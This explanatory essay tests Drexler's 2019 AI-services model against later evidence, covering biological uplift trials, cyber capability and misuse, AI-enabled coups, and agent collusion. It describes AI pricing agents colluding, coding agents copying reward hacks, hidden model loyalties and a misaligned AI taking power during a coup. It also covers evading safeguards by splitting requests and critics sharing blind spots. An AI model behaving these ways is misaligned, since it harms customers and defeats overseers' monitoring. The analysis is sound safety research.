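Laboratory work requires manual skill as well as correct information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with this work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned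 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Neither group received training in laboratory techniques, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Success meant completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and got further through most of the procedures. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not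 know enough to recognize bad answers.

The trial was too small to settle the question, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

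A factor of 1.4 is modest for one task but compounds over a project. In the five-step example, it raises the chance of success at each step from 30 percent to 42 percent and the chance of completing the project from 0.24 percent to 1.3 percent. If the true factor at every step were 2.62, the attackers would complete the project about 30 percent of the time. If it were 0.74, they would complete it only 0.05 percent of the time. The trial's results are therefore compatible with AI making either very little difference to an attacker or an enormous one.

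Hong and colleagues also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder than their tasks. But their participants used models that are now more than a year old. According to Transformer, AISI's own studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI. However, only a comparison group can show how much of that success was due to AI.

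### What the AI companies decided

Companies added safeguards in 2025 without waiting for these results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, describes three cases. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in this area as a precaution, while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to reach the company's early-warning level for chemical and biological risk.

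Anthropic also had some positive evidence of the danger. Zhang and colleagues report that in the company's own trials, AI had given novices notable help with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, though they also point out that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants. These decisions show that careful people inside the companies could not dismiss the danger. But a company may be unable to rule out a danger only because nobody has measured it well, so we can't infer from the decisions how likely an attack is.

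Specialized tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules have fewer safeguards than chatbots. One survey described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3 percent of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Another found that 23 percent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that more than 60 percent of those were fully open source. General models can now operate some of these tools for people who do not know how to use them. This is close to what Drexler described, in which one service coordinates others on a user's behalf.

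A company or university can restrict access to its most dangerous tools, but this works less well if an attacker can have them re-created. In October 2026, AISI reported testing whether leading coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. An agent with that ability would be an example of Drexler's service of developing new services and would weaken any policy that relies on keeping the original tool private.

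### Cyberattacks, where no laboratory is needed

Attacks on computers need no controlled materials, and an attacker can often retry a failed step with almost no effort. The five-step sum therefore leaves out less when every step is digital. AI has also improved quickly at these steps. According to AISI, models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2025, up from little more than a tenth in early 2024. The length of the tasks they could complete alone, measured by how long an expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.

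In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described long attacks as a weakness of AI models. Models ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors without a person's help. But by that spring, AISI had found two models that could complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end, the second being OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The doubling time had fallen to a few months. A simulation is easier to attack than a well-defended company, but these tests do measure whether a model can link steps together, which was hardest for earlier models.

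Criminals and governments already use AI in attacks. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion, while people made only the critical decisions. Hacking groups linked to governments have used AI to analyze known software flaws and to write code for their tools.

It is harder to tell how much additional harm this has caused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares several kinds of attack between 2024 and 2025. It judges that AI very likely contributed to the increase in phishing and faked videos, which Brundage and colleagues had warned about in 2018. AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords appears limited and is probably less important than other causes, although some of the attackers would probably not have tried without it. AI has mostly made existing methods faster or cheaper,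 and some of the recorded increase may come from better detection. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

None of this is evidence of a catastrophe. Fraud, extortion and espionage can do serious damage, but companies and governments usually recover. An attack that cut off electricity or water to a large population for weeks could kill many people, and the steps that AI now performs in tests would help an attacker attempt one. The attacker would still need a way to cause lasting physical damage and to stop engineers from restoring service.

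### How long safeguards keep abilities out of reach

A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. These safeguards have improved. AISI found that, for certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get around the safeguards of the later of two models released six months apart. But it found weaknesses in every system it tested, and in February 2026 it described an automated method for defeating even the best defenses.

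Drexler valued bounded tasks for safety, but they can make misuse harder to notice. A request for one system to plan an entire attack is plainly harmful, so the system has good reason to refuse. If someone divides the work into small requests and sends them to different services, each service may receive only a reasonable question about chemistry, programming or shipping. People who use AI in cyber operations already divide the work into smaller tasks because the models perform better that way. Detecting misuse spread across many services would require monitoring them together, which raises problems of privacy and of cooperation between competing companies.

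Safeguards on a company's computers don't restrict an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run in private. In July 2026, AISI reported that recent open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as the leading closed models had four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If that pattern holds, a company's safeguards may keep a new ability away from determined attackers for only a few months. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found in October 2026 that this works for open-weight models of proteins, but users may be able to restore the missing ability with further training.

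### When the bad actor is a government or an AI company

Uplift studies mostly test novices, whose lack of skill is the obstacle that AI is most likely to remove. Governments can hire experts, make or buy controlled materials, build laboratories and protect a project from their own police. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons program after it had joined the treaty banning such weapons. If a government has a 90 percent chance of success at each of the five steps without AI, it has a 59 percent chance of completing the project. AI that raised the chance at each step to 95 percent would raise the chance of completion to 77 percent. The proportional gain is small, but it applies to an actor that was already likely to succeed.

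Rulers may gain more from AI in another way, because it could reduce the number of people whose cooperation they need. Kulveit and colleagues described how citizens might gradually lose influence as institutions stop depending on their work. Forethought, a research organization, considered a deliberate and faster version of this problem in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). People who seize a country by force have always needed soldiers to follow them and officials to keep the government running, and many plots fail when some of these people refuse. Forethought's researchers described three ways in which AI could remove that obstacle:

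- a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys the leader and not the law;
- somebody who helps to build AI could give it a secret loyalty, which might pass to the later systems it helps to develop;
- a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion or designing weapons.

None of these requires a power-seeking AI. In the first case, the problem is perfect obedience, which a collection of bounded services could provide. There is some experimental evidence for the second. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but nobody has established that this would work in a system that people use, and some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it.

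The third depends on one developer getting far ahead of the others, which Drexler had thought fast progress could cause. For example, if two companies double the ability of their AI every year and one is six months ahead, its AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If research automation then makes progress ten times as fast at both companies, six months of progress equals five years at the old rate, so the leader's AI becomes 32 times as capable as its rival's even though its lead is still six months.

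Drexler also explained, in Section 31, why such a gap matters more than the level of ability. Bostrom had defined "superpowers" in areas such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation so that only one agent can have a particular superpower at a time. Drexler called abilities that are merely enormous by present standards "supercapabilities". If every major government has superintelligent help with hacking and defense, none of them can easily use it to dominate the rest, but a group that has the same help a year before anyone else might be able to. Drexler thought such dominance might or might not happen, depending partly on people's choices.

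The short delay before open-weight models catch up suggests that nobody had a wide lead in 2026, at least among released models. But when progress is speeding up, the gap in ability can widen even as the delay shrinks. At a doubling time of eight months, the 2025 delay of six to ten months corresponds to a difference of roughly 1.7 to 2.4 times in the length of tasks that models can complete. If the doubling time had fallen to four months by 2026, a delay of four to seven months would correspond to about 2 to 3.4 times. Leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

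Policies that reduce one of these dangers can increase another. Open-weight models make it harder for one company or government to monopolize AI, but they also give novices and criminals a system without safeguards. Strict limits on access keep dangerous abilities from most people but give a few people more power over everyone else. A middle course is to share the strongest systems among several institutions that can check one another, without publishing them. This is close to the division among organizations that Drexler considered.

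### Whether misuse alone could be an existential catastrophe

One argument that misuse alone could cause an existential catastrophe is that people can supply all the goals such a catastrophe requires, so the AI would only have to do its tasks well. A small group might want to kill as many people as possible, or a government might release a weapon that spreads much further than it intended.

AI could make a dictatorship permanent even if nobody wanted mass death. Past dictatorships have ended when soldiers refused to shoot, when the ruler died or when foreign armies won. AI soldiers and police would not refuse if their developers had built them to obey. A ruler might leave instructions for AI to enforce after the ruler's death, and a government that controlled the whole world would have no foreign armies to fear.

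The argument against this is that killing everyone is a very different task from killing millions of people. During an epidemic, people isolate themselves, scientists develop treatments, and some communities are remote enough to escape. Few groups have wanted human extinction, and those that did would still face the practical obstacles that defeated Aum Shinrikyo. The uplift studies provide no direct evidence about extinction, since their participants were answering questions or trying to make a harmless virus. A dictatorship that lasts for a century is not necessarily permanent, and AI that enforces a dead ruler's instructions might break down or meet circumstances the ruler did not foresee.

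Misuse could probably cause an existential catastrophe even if no AI had goals of its own. A seizure of power seems a more plausible way for this to happen than deliberate extinction, because far more people want power than want extinction, and a takeover only has to be irreversible to be existential. But the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives and past coups. The experiments concern attacks by novices, which seem less likely to be existential.

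Misuse may also be difficult to separate from the danger of AI with unwanted goals. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter noted that if AI systems took over a country on somebody's orders and then handed that person the power, this would be a sign that they were following instructions. But the commenter also thought that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and they could not easily use other people to control it, because anyone they asked to check the AI might expose the plot.

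## Whether connected services can come to act like an agent: theory in 2019, experiments since

Drexler also warned that services that are safe separately might start to behave like an agent with its own goal once people connect them. Unlike the dangers from coup plotters, criminals and careless companies, this could happen without anyone choosing to do something dangerous. In his 2019 report, he argues that it need not happen but admits that it could.

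### Why a group of rational agents is not automatically one agent

In Section 6, Drexler objected to informal discussions of AI safety that treated any collection of rational AI systems as a single larger agent. He called the case for doing so "extraordinarily weak". Every service in a collection may maximize a utility function without the collection maximizing anything.

For example, suppose three services help a company choose between delivery plans X, Y and Z. One ranks the plans by cost, one by speed and one by safety, and the company follows the majority.

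| Service ranks by | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Y | Z | X |
| Safety | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z by two to one, and Z beats X by two to one. A utility function for the whole group would have to satisfy

*u*(X) > *u*(Y) > *u*(Z) > *u*(X),

which is impossible, because no number is greater than itself. Each service has a perfectly consistent ranking, but the group has none.

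Agents that each choose rationally can also reach a result that is worse for all of them than another available one. Drexler thought that clients often benefit when services don't cooperate, as when one service finds fault with another's plan. The client can also consult one service and not its competitor, which would make no sense if the two were a single agent.

This argument shows only that a group need not act as one agent. Developers can make it do so, for example by adding a manager service that scores each plan for cost, speed and safety and picks the one with the highest weighted total. Competition might also make the group act more like an agent. A company that starts with plan Z would pay $1 to switch to Y, $1 to switch to X and $1 to switch back to Z, because a majority prefers each change, and would end up with its original plan and $3 less. A rival whose services rank plans consistently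 avoids this loss, so the more agent-like arrangement may win even if nobody set out to build an agent.

Drexler acknowledged that selection can produce agents without anyone intending it. Evolution had produced powerful agents, including people, from "lesser cognitive systems", so he concluded that the unintended emergence of dangerous agent behavior in AI "must be a real concern". Evolution had no designer or goal and needed only creatures that varied, reproduced and differed in how well they survived. AI services meet similar conditions, because developers release many versions and customers decide which ones spread.

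Because people select the services, the process may be closer to dog breeding than to the evolution of wolves. Dogs mostly do what people want because breeders kept the ones that did. But breeders can select only for traits they notice. Customers notice whether a service is fast and cheap, but they are unlikely to notice how it affects the many other services connected to it.

### Tropisms

Drexler argued that a world of AI services would tend toward all the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, without any part of the system planning it. He called such tendencies tropisms, the biological term for movements such as a plant's bending toward light. Software stays in use if it is valuable and doesn't disrupt its own operation, so the services that remain have traits that help them survive. Security services protect other programs from tampering. Competition drives many separate research projects,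 which together make AI more intelligent and improve other technology. Services acquire resources by selling something useful, or through "disservices such as theft or fraud".

Each of these activities can be limited in time and scope, so the system as a whole can gain power without any service seeking it. Drexler pointed out that the participants in the world economy already pursue all five goals. People don't expect the economy to have a mind that makes plans, even if they sometimes say it wants to grow. He also rejected the idea that such a system would turn itself into an agent to pursue these goals better, calling the argument circular because only something that was already an agent would act for that reason. Selection could still produce an agent, however, because it doesn't require anything in the system to aim to become one.

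A tropism can grow quickly from a small start. Suppose 1 percent of services have a feature that makes them hard to replace, such as storing customers' records in a format that competitors can't read. Customers abandon these services less often, so their numbers grow by 10 percent a month relative to the others. After *t* months their share of the market is

(0.01 × 1.1ᵗ) / (0.01 × 1.1ᵗ + 0.99).

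The share reaches about 50 percent after four years and 99 percent after eight. By then almost every service is hard to remove, even though none has the goal of surviving and the developers may have chosen the format for convenience.

Processes like this can do great harm, even catastrophic harm, without an agent that intends it. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria spread without any plan because the drugs kill their competitors, and doctors keep losing effective treatments as a result. Critch's story of automated companies that use up the world's drinking water describes a tropism large enough to end civilization.

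This scenario requires people to fail, for a long time, to stop something they can see. An agent that plans can conceal its aims until it is strong enough to act on them, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, whereas a tropism cannot deliberately wait or hide. The spread of a hard-to-replace feature would show up in market figures years before it was complete. That visibility helps only if someone has the authority to intervene and people can still manage without the services.

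### Collusion and shared blind spots

Services might also collude against the people who use them. Drexler considered this in Section 20, where he described a way to get trustworthy answers from untrusted systems by having some propose answers and others criticize them. The usual objection was that superintelligent systems would collude to deceive people. Drexler replied that collusion depends on conditions that developers can control.

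| Conditions that help collusion | Conditions that hinder it |
|---|---|
| There are few actors | There are many actors |
| Collusion can succeed even if some actors refuse | Collusion fails unless every actor joins |
| The actors have similar histories and objectives | The actors have different histories or opposed objectives |
| Decisions repeat, and everyone can observe them | Each decision happens once, and others mostly cannot observe it |
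| All the actors know that these conditions hold | The actors lack shared knowledge of much that matters to their strategy |

Drexler argued that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions on the right. Different systems produce a better range of proposals than one system, and different critics catch more mistakes. Developers can run fixed copies that keep no memory between problems, and give each copy only the information its task requires. Because a single critic can expose a deception, adding untrusted systems can make the whole arrangement more trustworthy.

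To see how much depends on the critics being different, imagine ten of them examining a deceptive answer. Each has a 30 percent chance of reporting the deception, and their chances are independent. The probability that all ten stay silent is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percent. Now suppose that in a fifth of cases the deception falls into a blind spot that all ten share, while in the other cases they are as good as before. The probability of silence becomes

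0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028 ≈ 0.22,

so the deception gets through almost eight times as often. Part of the increase comes from each critic being less reliable, since the average chance of a report has fallen to 24 percent. But ten independent critics at 24 percent would all stay silent only 6.4 percent of the time. Most of the damage comes from the overlap between them, and hiring more critics does not repair it. Even with a hundred critics, the deception would still get through a fifth of the time.

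The critics in this example fail together because they share a weakness, not because they collude, but the client cannot tell the difference from the outside.

This matters because many AI services now run on a few base models, general models that developers adapt to particular jobs. Ten critics with different names and instructions may all share one model's blind spots. If five ran on one base model and five on another, and the two models had unrelated blind spots of the same size, the probability that all ten stay silent would fall to about 11 percent. The improvement would be smaller if the two models had learned from much of the same text.

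A common base model also makes cooperation easier. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, count this as one advantage of AI teams over human ones, because copies of one model are less likely to be at odds with each other. This similarity is useful in a team that does what its owner wants, but in a panel of critics it is one of the conditions under which Drexler expected collusion.

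### What researchers look for in groups of AI systems

"Emergent" bad behavior can mean several things, which call for different remedies:

- **Harmful interaction:** each system does its own job, and the combination hurts somebody.
- **A shared bad habit:** systems pick up bad behavior from one another, without working together.
- **Pursuit of a goal by the whole:** the group works toward an end that nobody gave to any of its members.

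One way to recognize a goal is to interfere with its pursuit. A person whose usual route to work is blocked finds another. A group that pursues a goal should also compensate for interference, for example by replacing a member that stops cooperating. By contrast, a harmful interaction or a bad habit may end when the conditions that caused it change.

### Pricing programs that stop competing

Pricing is a good test of collusion, since competing firms serve customers well partly because they don't cooperate. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, examined whether simple learning programs would keep prices high without being told to. Each program set one firm's prices in a simulated market and learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning.

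A Q-learning program keeps a table with a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every situation *s*, meaning the recent prices, and every price *a* that it could charge. The number estimates the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program updates one entry:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *π* is the profit the firm has just earned, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest entry for the new situation *s*′. The number *δ* sets how much future profit counts, and *α* sets how fast the program learns. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry but occasionally tries a random one.

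Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions, each continuing until the programs' behavior settled. Two competing programs typically ended up charging somewhat less than a monopolist would, but substantially more than the competitive price. They had also learned to punish price cuts. When one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This punishment matters as evidence of collusion because high prices alone would not prove it, since a program that has learned badly may also charge too much.

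Adding competitors reduced the collusion, as one would expect from Drexler's conditions, though it was still substantial with three or four firms. The programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of this line of research, concludes that Q-learning finds collusive strategies too slowly to matter for a firm's objective. It also points out that the simulated competitors are committed to using the same algorithm.

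Language models do not need this long period of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms in runs of 300 rounds. Each agent could see both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The instructions told each agent to maximize its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was a machine. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

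The simulated market closely followed the one that Calvano and colleagues had used. An item costs 1 to produce, and a firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells

*q* = 100 × e^(4(2 − *p*)) / (e^(4(2 − *p*)) + e^(4(2 − *r*)) + 1)

items per round. Its profit is (*p* − 1) × *q*, which gives the following results:

| What the firms do | Price | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.47 | 22 each |
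| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 34 each |
| One undercuts a rival that charges 1.92 | 1.66 | 41 for the undercutter, 20 for the rival |

A firm that undercuts its rival gains about 7 in that round. If the rival then starts to compete, both firms lose about 11 in every round until prices recover. An agent that aims for long-term profit therefore has a good reason to leave its price alone if it expects retaliation.

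Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Agents charged more than the competitive price under both, but the first version led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. A manager could easily write either version without intending to fix prices.

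Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The researchers also found similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent. The latter result is evidence against the hope that a variety of systems will prevent collusion by itself. Differences between critics help because some critics have a job that conflicts with deception, whereas two sellers both profit from high prices even if their software differs.

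In a related experiment, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that sold several products divided the market between them.

These are mainly harmful interactions. Every agent followed its instructions, and customers paid higher prices as a result. The pair also behaves a little like a group with a goal, because punishing and forgiving bring prices back to the high level after a disturbance. But the goal is hardly new, since each agent had instructions to seek profit and the pair found a way for both to earn more. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the pair would pursue high prices by other means, such as keeping a third firm out of the market.

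Researchers have a harder time establishing how often this happens in real markets, because companies rarely disclose how their pricing software works. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also make each other behave worse by example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with agents that write software. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played. About 80 percent of that total came from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

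Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs. They also told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the fault. Cheating meant writing a program that gave the wrong answer the test required.

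In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier programs, usually with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted each one. The main results for gpt-5.6-luna are below, but they come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
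| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat afterward still cheated. Vaid suggests two explanations for the spread. An "accepted" label may work as permission, and the record also shows the agent a method that passes the test. Rejecting the cheat removes only the permission, because later agents can still see the method.

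In teams, a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and contained no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone but received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that did not receive it.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the unlabeled programs of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 planted agents were honest. When the planted honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the planted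 honest agents warned that the test was faulty, the share after three rounds was 12 percent.

The habit of cheating lasted about as long as the agents remembered it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39 percent of the time, close to the rate without any exposure. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

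This is a bad habit that spreads, and it gives little support to the idea of a group with its own goal. An agent gained nothing when its neighbor cheated, and the experiments showed no sign of agents recruiting others or defending the practice. The experiments were also limited, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

Even so, the results are a problem for the panel of critics. Ten critics that can read each other's accepted verdicts are not independent, even if they run on ten different base models. Drexler recommended systems without memory that work mostly unobserved, but teams of agents share files and messages because this makes them more productive.

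Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so putting agents in a team does not inevitably produce the behavior. Vaid warns against ranking companies on this result, because another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### New abilities and new goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of failures that can occur when AI systems interact. It distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion, in which agents cooperate although people want them to compete. It then describes seven factors that can lead to these failures: private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable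 feedback, difficulty in making commitments, security weaknesses and emergent agency.

The pricing experiments are a clear case of collusion, and the spread of cheating illustrates network effects, in which a small change to the agents or their connections can greatly change how the whole system behaves. Hammond and colleagues use "emergent agency" to mean that harmless systems may combine into something with different abilities or goals. They treat emergent capabilities and emergent goals as separate problems, and the evidence for the two is very different.

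It is easy to show that agents can gain new abilities by working together. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of a team that prepares a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze them. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. The researchers argue that AGI, which they define as a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as such a "patchwork". They cite Drexler's model as a precedent.

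Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to encourage this, because a business rarely needs the most expensive model for every task and can hire cheaper specialists. Common communication standards let agents find and use each other's skills. A better coordinating program might then suddenly make a whole network more capable, possibly without anyone noticing at first. They suggest watching for tasks that a group can do but none of its members can do alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

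In Drexler's model, general ability spread across many services is the normal and relatively safe case. Tomašev and colleagues go further and suggest that groups of agents could resemble corporations, which may have "motivational states distinct from those of their constituents". A company can pursue market share even when most of its employees care mainly about their wages. But founders, shareholders and the law set the company's goals, and managers pay people to serve them. The comparison therefore shows that a group can have a goal its members lack, but it is weaker evidence that such a goal would arise when nobody arranged it.

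In the experiments on pricing and cheating, no group developed a lasting goal beyond those given to its members. This is only mildly reassuring, because the experiments were poorly suited to finding such a goal. The language models did not change from round to round, and a session lasted at most a few hundred rounds. Selection among services, by contrast, would work through many generations of products, as developers copied those that sold and dropped the rest. An experiment on such selection would have to let successful agents multiply and unsuccessful ones disappear, then test whether the survivors compensated for interference.

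Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for networks of agents: rules for the markets in which agents deal with each other, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They expect the layers to be robust together if their failures are largely unrelated. That assumption failed for the ten critics, and it could also fail here because an AI judge, an AI monitor and the agents they supervise could all run on the same base model. But like Drexler, the researchers hope that a group may be easier to govern than a single powerful mind, because people can inspect the messages and payments between its members.

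### Whether small failures come first

Drexler expected "unintended, perverse interactions" among services to be routine and well known to researchers. In Section 11.7, he argued that developers would learn to avoid designs that produce unexpected behavior. He thought this inherently easier than controlling a self-modifying agent, which might work against its controllers. This hope depends on his general principle that small failures come before large ones.

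Research since then supports part of this. Economists found collusion among simple programs in simulated markets before companies could let language models set their prices. Vaid measured the spread of cheating on programming exercises, where it did no damage, and some of the remedies took little effort. In one experiment, a single cheater whose work carried no label led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced the number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Vaid also recommends that systems accept code only after it has passed hidden tests.

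But developers may not fix a failure they know about. Drexler wrote that they would study, avoid or tolerate peculiar errors, and they may well tolerate one that benefits the owner. An airline suffers when its plane crashes, so it wants to know why, whereas a firm whose software has stopped competing earns higher profits and has no reason to complain. Fish and colleagues collected their first results around the end of 2023 and later found the same behavior in GPT-5.2, even though the models' other abilities had improved enormously. Making a model more capable does not remove this problem, and may make the model better at earning the profit its owner asked for.

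A failure can also look like success until it has spread, because a cheat that the system accepts is recorded as finished work. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning in the team chat was much less effective when it came after the system had accepted the cheat. After the warning, 82 percent of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

Developers may miss the small failure if they test each service separately. An agent that cheats 7 percent of the time when alone might pass a safety test and then cheat 94 percent of the time in a team. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend testing systems in groups. A company can do that with its own agents but cannot easily test every combination of them with other companies' agents.

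Drexler's principle is weakest where harm depends on a threshold. Suppose that nine agents read each program, and that each reader of a cheat has a 10 percent chance of copying it. One cheat then leads to 0.9 further cheats on average, each of those leads to another 0.9, and so on. The total, including the first, is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

The developers find ten bad programs, correct them and reasonably conclude that the problem is small. If they later connect the agents more closely, so that 20 read each program, every cheat leads to two more, even though the agents themselves are no worse than before. After ten steps there have been more than 2,000 cheats, and the number keeps doubling until there are no new agents left to read the programs.

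In this example, a small failure came first. It showed that agents copy cheats, but not how many connections would turn a nuisance into an epidemic. The developers could have worked that out from that early failure by measuring the rate of copying. Aviation learns from small failures because investigators examine the wreckage and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. Stock markets have circuit breakers to halt trading. A network of services owned by many companies has no obvious equivalent, unless the companies or their governments agree on who may investigate it and who may switch it off.

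## Whether AI-based defenses could contain a dangerous agent: the 2019 plan and its tests by 2026

Drexler expected somebody to build an AGI agent eventually, and he did not assume that it would have good goals. But he thought that governments could use AI services beforehand to prepare defenses that the agent could not overcome. This plan, which he set out in Sections 29, 31 and 32 of the 2019 report, was his main reason for thinking that people could avoid catastrophe.

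### Preparing before the agent arrives

Drexler expected people to have superintelligent services before a superintelligent agent appeared, whereas in the usual story of an AI takeover, the agent appears in a world with nothing else like it. The services would make it easier to build an agent, but they could also design and operate defenses against one. The agent would then face opponents as intelligent as itself, with far more equipment and a head start.

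The head start matters because, by Bostrom's definition, a supercapability becomes a superpower only if the agent is substantially better in that area than the rest of civilization combined. An agent that could find every flaw in a power company's software within an hour would have a supercapability by the standards of 2019, but this would not help it attack a company whose own AI had found and repaired the same flaws a year earlier.

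Drexler proposed four measures for creating such a world:

- contests in which superintelligent "red teams" design attacks and "blue teams" design defenses, using simulations that lean toward the attackers on technology but give the defenders much larger resources;
- early deployment of the defenses that do well in these contests, with computing power and equipment to spare;
- continuing surveillance of physical activity, to establish the most that any untrusted actor could do;
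- physical security measures that stop an actor from turning a threatening capability into an attack.

The plan does not require anyone to give an AGI agent good goals. Drexler thought that people could coexist with superintelligent agents that did not share their values, much as people coexist with each other under law. He also saw a moral advantage in this approach, because some future AI systems may deserve to be treated as persons, and a world with strong security would not have to enslave or ban them to be safe.

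The contests would have to be extraordinarily thorough. Drexler wrote that they called for a good approximation to "technological completion", Bostrom's term for a state in which a civilization has every important technology that is possible, though Drexler needed only the designs. If the red teams overlook one kind of attack, the defenders may have nothing ready for it, and a hostile agent needs only one attack that works. Large reserves would help much less against an entirely new attack than against one that resembled those in the contests.

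### Time to prepare, and who might object

The plan fails if a dangerous agent arrives before the defenses are in place. AI can greatly speed up the design of a defense, but installing sensors, replacing equipment in power stations and negotiating treaties may still take years. If services design a complete defense in a month but installing it takes five years, an agent that appears after two years will face less than half of it.

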